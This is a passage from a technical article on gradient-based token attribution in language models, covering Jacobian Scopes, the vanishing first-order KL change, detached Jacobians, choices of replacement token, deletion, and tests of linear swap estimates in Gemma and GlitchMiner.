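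where θ is the angle between the shift and the gradient. The cosine is at most 1, so the change is at most ε‖gᵢ‖, and it reaches this value when δ has length ε and points along the gradient. The norm is thus the largest effect, per unit of distance, that any small shift of the token's embedding can have.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply the same inequality to prompts that ask the same question in different words. The linear estimate of the difference in log-probability is at most the gradient norm times the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. In Llama 3.2 3B, this distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The upper bound on the estimate never became low enough to guarantee similar predictions. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also tended to be more sensitive to wording.

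The output may change little even when the limit is high, because the shift between two prompts may be almost at right angles to the gradient. The inequality also limits only the linear estimate, not the true change, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that this estimate may introduce errors.

### Three choices of direction

Semantic Scope sets v to the target token's row of U, so v·y is the target's logit and the score is the ordinary gradient norm of that logit. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 1B describes a person as "liberal" or "conservative". The method traces "liberal" mainly to "Columbia" in the prompt, and "conservative" to "the South".

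The target's logit is not its probability. *DataDignity* (2026), which traces model answers to training documents, gives the gradient of the target's log-probability at the final hidden state:

∂ log p(target)/∂y = u_target − Σᵥ pᵥuᵥ

Here uᵥ is token v's row of U and pᵥ is its predicted probability. The second term is the probability-weighted average of U's rows. A shift that raises every logit by the same amount leaves the log-probability unchanged, but Semantic Scope counts the shift as influence.

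Temperature Scope measures how sensitive the model's confidence is to changes in a token's embedding. It splits y into its length ‖y‖ and its direction ŷ, so the logits are ‖y‖ times Uŷ. Increasing ‖y‖ while ŷ stays fixed scales all the logits by the same factor, which makes the distribution more sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues therefore set v to ŷ, which makes the score the norm of the gradient of ‖y‖. They show that the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, always falls as ‖y‖ grows if ŷ stays fixed. Changing an embedding usually changes ŷ too, and the entropy argument doesn't cover the effect of that change.

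This score was designed mainly for series of numbers. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic series, the highest scores went to earlier stretches that resembled the most recent values.

The third method, Fisher Scope, concerns the whole predicted distribution. The ordinary gradient is of no use in calculating the method's direction.

### Why the first-order change in KL divergence is zero

The usual measure of how far a new distribution q is from the original distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

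KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

Let q be the model's prediction after an embedding shifts by δ. Only q depends on δ, so the derivative of the divergence with respect to any coordinate of δ is

−Σₖ (pₖ/qₖ) ∂qₖ

At δ = 0, q equals p, every ratio is 1, and the expression becomes −Σₖ ∂qₖ. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero. The gradient of the divergence is therefore zero however much the model depends on the token, as in the case Hanna and colleagues describe.

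The first term that does not vanish is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ(JᵢᵀFJᵢ)δ, where F = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predicted distribution responds to movements of y in each direction. A second-order formula would normally need the network's own second derivatives, but here they are multiplied by the first derivative of the divergence, which is zero at the actual input. JᵢᵀFJᵢ is therefore the divergence's exact matrix of second derivatives at that input. Halving a small shift reduces the divergence to about a quarter.

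Averaged over small shifts in all directions, the divergence is proportional to

Σₖ λₖ‖uₖᵀJᵢ‖²

where the uₖ are now the eigenvectors of F, and λₖ is the strength of the distribution's response along uₖ. Fisher Scope sets v to u₁, the direction with the strongest response, and drops the rest. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, u₁ accounts for about 37 per cent of the sum of the λₖ on average, and the first ten directions account for about 65 per cent. Using up to 256 directions improved the results of the ablation tests only slightly.

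This result affects any definition of sensitivity that uses a limit. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* defines a token's sensitivity as the change in the output distribution divided by the size of the perturbation, in the limit as that size goes to zero. If KL divergence measures the change, every token scores zero, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. The definition needs a different measure of distance, or it must divide by the squared size.

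In the two-word model, the divergence between the original and new predictions for "great good" is approximately ½ × 0.00247 × δ² for a small shift δ. Even with an exact second derivative, this quadratic formula is not necessarily exact for larger shifts.

| Change to the embedding of "great" | Quadratic estimate of KL | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by −0.1, to no token | 0.0000123 | 0.0000127 |
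| Replace with "good", a shift of −2 | 0.0049 | 0.0107 |
| Replace with "dull", a shift of −6 | 0.044 | 0.676 |

The estimate is 3 per cent too low for the small shift, while the true value for "dull" is 15 times the estimate. If the gradient measures only local sensitivity, the small shift in the first row is the only test of the formula.

### A linear map that is exact at one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, describes a model's run on one text in a different way. For a given text, Golden constructs one matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each token such that

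y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺eᵢ

almost exactly. The construction relies on the fact that many operations in a transformer have the form A(x)·x, where A(x) itself depends on the input. Swish, a common activation function, multiplies x by sigmoid(x). Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. Attention mixes vectors from different positions, using weights that the model computes from the text. Golden runs the model, then treats the sigmoid values, divisors and attention weights from that run as constants while differentiating. In models without added bias terms, everything that remains is linear. Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian.

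For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the first version of Golden's paper gives a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ at ordinary numerical precision. A revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses double precision and reduces the error to below 10⁻¹³ in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Multiplying the embeddings by the ordinary Jacobian does not come close to reproducing the output.

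A single Swish unit shows how a map can be exact at one input and wrong at another. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The detached map fixes the sigmoid at 0.881 and multiplies every input by that value. The ordinary derivative at x = 2 is 1.091, which is the slope of the tangent line there.

| Input x | Actual Swish output | Detached map, 0.881x | Tangent line at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
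| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

The detached map reproduces the output at x = 2 but has the wrong slope there, because it ignores the change in the sigmoid. It therefore does not measure local sensitivity, despite the first paper's title. The tangent line has the right slope, but it also gives the wrong output at −2. In a full model, replacing one token can change the attention weights, divisors and sigmoid values at every later position, so the new text can have different matrices even for the tokens that stayed the same.

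Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is "extremely different" a short distance away, but treats this as a minor problem for language models because their inputs occupy only separate points in the embedding space. That is reasonable for describing one run. The gaps between those points make the problem worse for predicting edits, however, since the nearest text may lie well beyond the distance at which the Jacobian stops being accurate.

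Exact reproduction is also easy, since for any non-zero input e and any output y, the matrix yeᵀ/‖e‖² turns e into y. Golden's matrices are more informative because their constants come from the model's actual run. Multiplying Jᵢ⁺eᵢ by a token's row of U gives the part of that token's logit that comes from position i with the constants held fixed, and these parts add up to the logit. But they leave out any effect an input token has through the constants. A word such as "not" may matter mainly because it changes how the model processes its neighbours.

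The maps can still carry some content from one text to another. Golden took a matrix from an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into Qwen 3 8B's run on the second prompt. The model then continued with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". This pilot used a handful of prompts and did not test whether the map predicts the model's ordinary output on the new text.

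### Directions that lead to no token

The gradient norm reflects sensitivity in every direction in embedding space, but only a finite set of directions leads from one token to another. Suppose we give each embedding in the two-word model a second coordinate, set it to zero for all three words, and add ten times its value at the first position to the logit. The output stays the same for all nine texts. But the gradient is now (1, 10) at the first position, with a norm of 10.05, and (1, 0) at the second, with a norm of 1. The first word seems about ten times as influential, yet swapping "great" for "dull" lowers the logit by 6 at either position. The model really is more sensitive at the first position, but only to changes in the second coordinate, which is the same for every word.

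The steepest direction may be far from the direction to any other token, although a large vocabulary probably leaves no direction completely unused. If the directions to other tokens in the 1,024-coordinate version of Qwen3.5 were random, a typical one would have a cosine of about 0.03 with the gradient, positive or negative, and the best would reach only about 0.14. Moving towards that best token would then change the output at about 14 per cent of the rate given by the gradient's norm. Trained embeddings are not random, so the true figure has to be measured.

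The gradient's norm also depends on how the embedding coordinates are scaled. Suppose one coordinate is doubled in every embedding and halved again before the first layer. The model's output on any text stays the same, but that coordinate of the gradient halves. If the gradient at one position lies mostly along this coordinate and the gradient at another does not, the change can reverse which of them has the larger norm. The estimated effect of swapping one token for another is the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two embeddings. It stays the same because the coordinate doubles in the difference and halves in the gradient.

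One response is to keep only directions along the surface of the data, as Anders and colleagues recommend. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) applies this remedy to the Jacobian of a model's inner states. For token embeddings, which are isolated points, a simpler option is to divide each swap estimate by the distance to the new token and keep the largest absolute value. This is still a local rate of change, but only in directions that lead to other tokens.

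*MASE* (2025) perturbs the embeddings around the text and fits a linear approximation to the model's responses. Its score describes the average sensitivity over a region instead of the sensitivity at a single point, so it depends on the size of the region.

### Judging local sensitivity by removing tokens

Liu and colleagues tested their scores on six models, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of narrative passages whose last word is hard to predict without the wider context. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences with English translations, and the models had to predict the end of the translation. For each method, they replaced the embeddings of the top-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros, measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct token, and averaged it over the three percentages. A larger fall means the prediction depended more heavily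 on the tokens the method picked.

| Model and dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, IWSLT2017 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, IWSLT2017 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
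| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IWSLT2017 | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT2017 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, IWSLT2017 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
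| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

A fall of 1.32 leaves the correct token with about 27 per cent of its original probability, while the fall of 0.26 for random tokens leaves 77 per cent. The best of the three Scopes did significantly better than the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 rows. Of the other two, one was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the row for Gemma-3 4B with IWSLT2017. Semantic Scope, the plain gradient norm, did less well. It outperformed both older methods in six rows and trailed the better of them in the other six, including all four Qwen rows.

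Fisher and Temperature Scope succeed at finding tokens that support the correct token, which is surprising because neither method uses the correct token's identity. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's likely predictions depend on the same tokens that move the whole distribution. Another possible explanation is that the three methods that do use the correct token differentiate its logit, while the test measures its log-probability. The comparison did not include the gradient of the log-probability.

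The researchers also used the older methods in an unusual form. They multiplied embedding and gradient coordinate by coordinate and took the length of the resulting vector, whereas the standard token score sums the products. They treated integrated gradients the same way. Taking the length discards the sign, so a token that counts against the correct answer can rank near the top, even though removing it would help the model. The results therefore provide little evidence about the signed scores.

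Liu and colleagues also object to the path that integrated gradients uses. Close to the all-zero baseline, they found large gradients concentrated on the earliest tokens, whatever their meaning. They attribute this to attention sinks, early positions that draw a large share of the model's attention regardless of content. In the "liberal" example, integrated gradients gave so much weight to early tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

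Ablation tests are poorly suited to judging a local measure, because zeroing an embedding is a large change. If a gradient is not a prediction about edited text, the results of these tests are not evidence for or against it. A test that suited the strict view would shift the embeddings very slightly, and any correctly computed gradient would pass. The linear estimate of the effect of zeroing an embedding is also not the gradient's norm but −eᵢ·gᵢ, where eᵢ is the embedding and gᵢ is the gradient. Liu and colleagues conclude from the ablation tests that "local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for genuine causal relevance". This is an empirical claim about large changes, and it goes beyond the local reading.

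The tests support part of this view. On average, replacing the embeddings of tokens with high local sensitivity with zeros has a far larger effect than doing the same to random groups of tokens. But the results depend on what replaces the original embeddings. When Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with the embedding of a padding token, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 cases. On Gemma-3 1B with LAMBADA, however, the five gradient methods had scored from 0.69 to 1.67 with zeros, but all scored 0.80 or 0.81 with the padding embedding, against 0.63 for random tokens.

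## Which change to the text the gradient is asked about

In the ablation tests of *Jacobian Scopes*, zero vectors and padding embeddings gave different results, although both served to remove the same tokens. Gradient scores involve the same choice. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes in every direction, but predicting an effect also takes a direction and a distance. If a vector r replaces the embedding eᵢ at position i, the estimated fall in the output f is

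f(text) − f(text with r at position i) ≈ gᵢ·(eᵢ − r)

This is the swap estimate with its sign reversed, so a positive score means the token supports the output. Using another vector s instead of r adds gᵢ·(r − s) to the score. That amount varies by position with the gradient, so a different replacement can change how the tokens rank.

In the two-word model, the logit is the sum of the embeddings, which are 4 for "great", 2 for "good" and −2 for "dull". The logit's gradient is 1 at both positions, but the scores for "great good" still depend on the replacement.

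| Replacement | Fall in logit for "great" | Fall in logit for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 4 | 2 |
| "dull" | 6 | 4 |
| Nearest other token | 2 | −2 |
| Random token from the vocabulary, on average | 2.67 | 0.67 |

"Good" counts towards a positive review when compared with "dull", but against one when compared with its nearest neighbour, "great". The logit is linear, so approximation error causes none of this disagreement.

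### Gradient times input as a move to the zero vector

If r is the zero vector, the formula reduces to gᵢ·eᵢ, which is gradient times input. *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) derives this score by defining a word as important if setting its embedding to zero lowers the probability of the predicted class. The plain gradient follows from a different definition, which allows the embeddings to shift a limited distance in any direction and uses the shift that lowers the probability most.

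The researchers then tested six methods on text classifiers, including one based on BERT. Methods derived from small shifts in any direction did best when the test allowed such shifts, while gradient times input and integrated gradients tended to do best when the test replaced embeddings with zeros. A method's rank in an ablation test therefore depends partly on whether the method and the test change the embeddings in the same way.

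The zero vector is usually not the embedding of any token. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) treats it as a mask token outside the vocabulary. Its method multiplies embeddings by numbers between 0 and 1, which shortens a vector without changing its direction, but text has no equivalent of a partly present token. Setting an embedding to zero also leaves its position in the text, so a model that adds position vectors still receives the one for that position.

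The zero vector is not necessarily neutral either. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) reports that replacing tokens with zeros often gave high scores to punctuation and to uninformative words such as "to". That method measures the effect of each replacement by running the model, so even a perfect linear estimate of the move to zero would have given the same scores.

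### What other replacements measure

Each common replacement corresponds to a different question about the original token.

| Replacement | What the score estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | The effect of losing the embedding but keeping the position | Depends on where zero lies among the embeddings |
| Mask token | The effect of hiding a word that the model may infer from its neighbours | A classifier may never have seen it while learning its task |
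| Unknown token | The effect of knowing that a word is there but not which one | Can also be unfamiliar to the classifier |
| Padding token | The effect of substituting a token with little content | May signal the end of a text |
| Nearest other token | The effect of a slight change in wording | Can be small even if the word is essential |
| Sampled plausible word | The average effect of choosing this word over likely alternatives | Close to zero if the context dictates the word |

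Researchers disagree about which replacement is best. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) argues for the unknown token because models such as BERT learn to fill masks with words that fit, which would make the scores too low. Whether the scores are too low depends on what they are meant to measure. If "not" is easy to guess from its neighbours, a low score correctly shows that masking it removes little information, but it does not show how the sentence would read without it.

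Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens. With each method, they removed the same random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of tokens from each text and measured how accurately BERT and RoBERTa classifiers labelled the result. They take a large fall in accuracy to mean that the altered texts are unfamiliar to the model. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and with a technique that hides tokens from the model's attention. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate when removed tokens were replaced with zero vectors than when they were replaced with mask tokens.

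Sampled words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. But accuracy is a doubtful measure of unfamiliarity for them, because a plausible word such as "bad" can add evidence for a different label.

Hase and colleagues also explain why unfamiliar replacements matter. Suppose a classifier has learned the sentiment of single words. Masking any word gives the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. The classifier's output for that input depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting values of its weights, yet every word's score is calculated from it. When the researchers included texts with randomly removed tokens in training, the differences between the replacements almost disappeared, and accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points. Much of the difference between replacements therefore depends on what the model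 has seen in training.

### Dividing a reward with a null token

The choice of replacement also matters in the training method of Wu and colleagues, which divides a reward model's rating of a reasoning step among the step's tokens. They score the influence Iᵢ of each token with the swap estimate for a "null" token, with the sign reversed:

Iᵢ ≈ gᵢ·(eᵢ − e_null)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the rating. If R is the rating of the step, each token receives

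R + ½wᵢR, where wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ|Iⱼ|

The weight wᵢ is the token's share of the total influence in the step.

Wu and colleagues chose the reward model's padding token as the null token. It has some meaning, since in Qwen models it also marks the boundaries between documents during training. But it almost never occurs inside a worked solution, and its embedding is a real one that the reward model was trained with. They compared it with three alternatives by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each and averaging its accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

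| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer only | 48.0% |
| Also the step rating, the same for every token | 50.6% |
| Step rating divided using the padding token | 53.8% |
| Step rating divided using the average embedding of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Step rating divided using the zero vector | 51.4% |
| Step rating divided using the token that ends a response | 50.3% |

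The last four versions compute the gradient the same way and differ only in the vector they subtract from the embedding. Their results span 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points gained by dividing the ratings when the padding token's embedding was subtracted. When the embedding of the token that ends a response was subtracted instead, dividing the ratings did no better than giving every token the full rating. The paper gives no error margins, so the smaller differences may be noise.

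Wu and colleagues attribute the end-of-response token's poor result to its close link with completing an answer, which is what the reward model judges. They also suggest that the zero vector and the average embedding make the estimate less reliable because they did not appear in the reward model's training. But the method never runs the reward model with the null token in place, so an unfamiliar vector cannot disrupt the calculation of the score. It can only make the true effect of the substitution harder to predict or less useful to know.

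The method beat training on final answers alone in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, with average gains between 2.5 and 9.4 points. With it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the best accuracy of final-answer training in a quarter to a third as many training steps. The comparison with undivided step ratings is better evidence for the token scores than the total gain is, because both versions in that comparison use the same ratings.

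The paper does not compare the estimates with how much the rating actually changes when the padding token replaces a token. It also does not try shuffling the scores among the tokens of a step, which would show whether the gain depends on rewarding the right tokens.

The method ignores the sign of the estimate, so a token that lowers the rating of a good step earns a bonus just like one that raises it. When Wu and colleagues used the sign to give bonuses to tokens that raise the rating and penalties to tokens that lower it, average accuracy fell from 53.8 to 52.6 per cent. They suggest that the bonuses and penalties within a step did not balance. Accuracy may also have fallen because the estimated signs are often wrong, which only actually replacing tokens could settle.

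The result itself is uncertain. In the conference version of the paper, Wu and colleagues report the same two figures for a different comparison, between a single gradient (52.6) and integrated gradients (53.8). They also divide the rating with a different formula in that version, in which the sign does count, but report the same accuracies for the models trained with it. The two figures are therefore weak evidence about either the sign or the number of gradients.

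### Swapping tokens for near neighbours

A null token is meant to remove information, whereas a near neighbour keeps most of it. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* uses near neighbours for models that users can access only by sending text, so no gradient is available. The method replaces a word with each of several neighbours and samples many answers to the original and altered prompts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. A separate model turns the answers into vectors. The word's score is the distance between the two sets of vectors, averaged over the neighbours. To test whether chance could explain a distance, the method repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the distance.

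The formal definition is modelled on a derivative, but the procedure departs from it in two ways. First, the experiments used synonyms suggested by GPT-4 as neighbours, rather than the nearest tokens in the tested model's embedding space. For "Defendant", the synonyms were "Accused", "Respondent" and "Litigant". Second, the definition divides the change in output by the size of the step, but the algorithm does not, so a word may score highly just because its synonyms are further away.

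These scores measure how much the answers depend on wording. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model is stable. But the model could give the same answer when a symptom is replaced by a synonym and still base that answer entirely on the symptom. Deleting the symptom would test this.

A swap estimate has the smallest error bound when the replacement is the nearest token, because the bound grows with the squared distance between the embeddings. A researcher who chooses the nearest token for this reason gets a more reliable estimate, but only for that swap.

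### Why deletion has no displacement vector

A text of n tokens, each with d coordinates, is a point in a space of n × d dimensions. Deleting a token gives a point in a space of (n − 1) × d dimensions. One point can't be subtracted from the other, so there is no difference vector to multiply by the gradient.

The difference matters because deletion changes more than the deleted token. Every later token moves to a new position. Attention also changes, because each position's attention weights add up to 1 and are now shared among fewer tokens. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, the attention from "metric" to "amazing" is 0.07. Replacing "is" with the unknown token raises it to 0.08, while deleting "is" raises it to 0.12 because the two words are then next to each other.

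A zero vector does not stop its position from receiving attention either. In a simple attention layer without position vectors or added constants, the position's raw score is 0, which softmax turns into e⁰ = 1 before dividing by the total.

A small change to the two-word model shows how much this can matter. If the logit is the average of the embeddings instead of their sum, "great good" has a logit of 3 and the gradient is ½ at both positions.

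| Word | Gradient times input | Fall when the embedding becomes zero | Fall when the word is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "good" | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a linear model scores a text by averaging one value per token, and the text "good great" has values 2 and 4. Gradient times input gives "good" a score of 1, which is exactly how much the average falls when the embedding of "good" is set to zero. But deleting "good" leaves only "great", which raises the average from 3 to 4. The score has the wrong sign for deletion, even though the model is linear for texts of a fixed length.

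Hiding a token from attention is partway between replacing it and deleting it, because the other tokens share its attention weight but keep their positions. This change has a displacement, since the token's entry in the attention mask falls from 1 to 0, and a program can differentiate with respect to that entry. Hase and colleagues used such gradients to search for the tokens that matter most to a prediction. On BERT classifiers trained in the usual way, the search did worse than trying random sets of tokens with the same amount of computation. This was true by both of their measures on all five data sets in their main comparison.

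### Deletion as a series of flips

HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues on classifiers that read characters, avoids the problem by giving each word a fixed number of character slots, with padding at the end. Deleting the "c" from "actor" becomes four flips: "c" to "t", "t" to "o", "o" to "r", and "r" to padding. HotFlip adds the estimated effects of these flips and divides the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, because a longer series would otherwise have an advantage. The shift stops at the end of the word, so N stays small. Even so, deletions and insertions took longer to generate than single flips, and the researchers left them out when they trained a classifier to resist the attack.

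With whole tokens, the shift would have to run to the end of the text. The estimated change in output from deleting token i would be

Σₖ (eₖ₊₁ − eₖ)·gₖ + (e_pad − eₙ)·gₙ

where k runs from i to n − 1. For the fourth token of a 20-token text, this means 17 replacements. One backward pass still supplies all the gradients, so the main cost is in accuracy. If each replacement covers the same distance, the squared length of the whole move is 17 times that of one swap, and so is the error bound at the same curvature. Deleting the first token of a 2,000-token prompt would take 2,000 replacements.

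The sum also describes the edit poorly. It treats each later word as if its neighbour had replaced it, although the words and their order stay the same. A transformer may barely respond to such a shift, but the linear estimate will be small only if many large terms cancel. The final text also ends with a padding token, so it is not the same as the shorter text.

### Using the gradient to remove words

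In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used gradient times input to estimate how removing a word would change the probability of the predicted label. They state that this estimate selects the same words for removal as an exhaustive search, but give no figures. The claim is about which words rank lowest, not the size of the effects. Their models used recurrent networks, so the claim may not hold for transformers.

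Their main experiment repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the prediction stays the same. In one example, a model answers "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage of text. When the question is cut to "did", the model gives the same answer and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions about passages shrank to 2.27 words and questions about images to 2.30. People shown the shortened questions scored 31.7 for passages and 40.6 for images, compared with 80.6 and 76.1 for people shown the originals.

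These results do not show that the gradient scores were wrong about the deletions, because the model did keep its prediction when it was run on each shortened text. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest score. Deleting it made the question unanswerable for a person but hardly changed the model's confidence, so the low score correctly reflected the word's effect on the model. Feng and colleagues attribute the results to the model's overconfidence on inputs unlike its training data. When they trained the models to be uncertain about shortened texts, the average shortened passage question grew to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

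The experiment does show that the score of one deletion reveals little about the next. In another question, "advertisement" ranked as the most important word by measured leave-one-out effect at one step, and as the least important after a single unimportant word was removed. Redundant words can also hide each other's effects. Even exact scores for single deletions therefore do not predict what happens when several words are deleted.

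### How correctly computed scores can disagree

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain such disagreements in general terms. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear function to the model near the input. The methods differ in how they measure the error of the fit and in the neighbourhood they use, which is the set of altered inputs on which the linear function has to match the model.

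| Method | Altered inputs |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Random shifts in all directions, as their size approaches zero |
| SmoothGrad, an average of gradients at randomly shifted inputs | Random shifts of a chosen typical size |
| Gradient times input | The whole input multiplied by a factor just below 1 |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input multiplied by factors from 0 to 1 |
| Occlusion and SHAP | Inputs with some features set to zero |

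Under this account, gradient times input describes exactly what happens when the input shrinks very slightly. Using the score to predict what happens when an embedding becomes zero is an extrapolation.

Han and colleagues prove that no method can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model belongs to the class of simple functions used for the fit. If a linear function matches the model well in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is always at least as large as the gap between the model and the best linear function overall. They illustrate this with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 numerical features. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion were better at identifying unimportant features when the test replaced features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad were better when it added random noise. The text experiments in *Are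 Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* show the same pattern.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, but even there, the plain gradient and gradient times input can give different scores without either being wrong. The plain gradient is a rate of change per unit of embedding, while gradient times input measures the effect of the whole embedding.

For discrete inputs, Han and colleagues reject all eight methods and recommend new ones that fit the model's outputs over discrete changes. This conclusion treats the tokens as the input, but the network takes vectors, which have continuous neighbourhoods. The swap estimate combines continuous and discrete changes, because it fits a linear function in a vanishingly small neighbourhood of one token's embedding and then applies it at another token's embedding some distance away.

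The fit does not guarantee that the function still holds there. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that common explanations reveal nothing new about a model's behaviour under weak or no assumptions, and become informative only if the model is known to be robust or simple. For a token swap, this means the model must have low curvature between the two embeddings, which may be true of one replacement but not another.

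## How well the linear estimate predicts real replacements

Researchers seldom know how strongly a model's output curves between two token embeddings, but they can check the linear estimate by swapping the tokens and running the model. Few studies have done this. More have tested the same formula on the network's internal state vectors, multiplying the gradient at one state by the difference between two states to estimate the effect of replacing one with the other. The reported agreement ranges from a weak correlation to errors of a few per cent.

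### Token swaps in Gemma

Cardoso and colleagues ran the most direct test, using Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They used the activation of a single feature inside the model as the output. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe a model's internal state as a few active features out of a large set, about 16,000 here. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as text about magnets or words like "bit" and "little". The task was to find a prompt of about ten tokens that activates a chosen feature as strongly as possible.

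For 50 features, the researchers tried new replacements on prompts from earlier searches that had used the swap estimate. They drew 64 replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and another 64 from tokens to which Gemma assigned high probability at that position. They ran the model on every altered prompt and, for each swap that raised the activation, looked up its rank in the gradient's ordering of the vocabulary.

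Among the top 1,024 tokens, successful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranking. But those near the top tended to help more, so they contributed a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

These two results are compatible. Suppose the list has four equal parts and one swap in ten succeeds in each. If a success raises the activation by 5 on average in the top part and by 1 elsewhere, the top part has only a quarter of the successes but five eighths of the total gain. This pattern would arise if each estimate were the true effect plus a sizeable error. Most swaps have small true effects, so their rank depends mostly on the error. The few swaps whose effects are much larger than the error still rank near the top. A feature that responds mainly to one or two words would have this distribution of effects.

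This noise is tolerable when a program runs the model on dozens of tokens from the top of the list, but not when a researcher relies on a single estimate. In these data, knowing that a token ranks 10th rather than 900th gives almost no information about whether the swap would raise or lower the activation.

However, the even spread applies only to the top of the ranking. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the best 1,024 are the top 0.4 per cent, and their estimates may be nearly equal. When Cardoso and colleagues drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, tokens with better estimates succeeded more often. The gradient therefore helps to separate promising tokens from the rest, but it hardly helps to rank the most promising ones.

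Among the tokens to which Gemma assigned high probability, the successes instead clustered at both ends of the ranking, with a roughly even spread in between. Those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient ranked them among the worst replacements in the vocabulary, yet they raised the activation. How often this happens is unclear, because the researchers counted successes without dividing by the number of replacements they tried at each rank, and punctuation may simply be very common among Gemma's likely tokens. Still, an error that affects a whole class of tokens in the same direction is worse for a search than random noise, because drawing more tokens from the top of the ranking never corrects it.

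The paper's own program, ADAPT, therefore uses the gradient ranking for about half of its steps and Gemma's predictions for the other half. It found stronger activations than a purely gradient-guided search for 70.4 per cent of 486 features, although it also starts from better prompts and keeps a more varied set of them. The gradient-guided search did better than a search without gradients on features in the early layers and slightly worse in the last layers. This may be because more layers lie between the embeddings and a late feature, which gives the output more opportunity to curve.

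### Staying close to the starting token

If the error grows with distance, a program can reduce it by considering only nearby tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses this principle to search for glitch tokens, which a model handles badly, usually because they were rare in its training data. When asked to repeat such a token, the model produces something else.

The output in this search is the entropy of the model's prediction at the point where it should repeat the token. The program computes the gradient of this entropy at one token's embedding, finds the 32 nearest tokens, and uses the swap estimate to predict the entropy for each. It then runs the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest true entropy. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it with three differently worded prompts.

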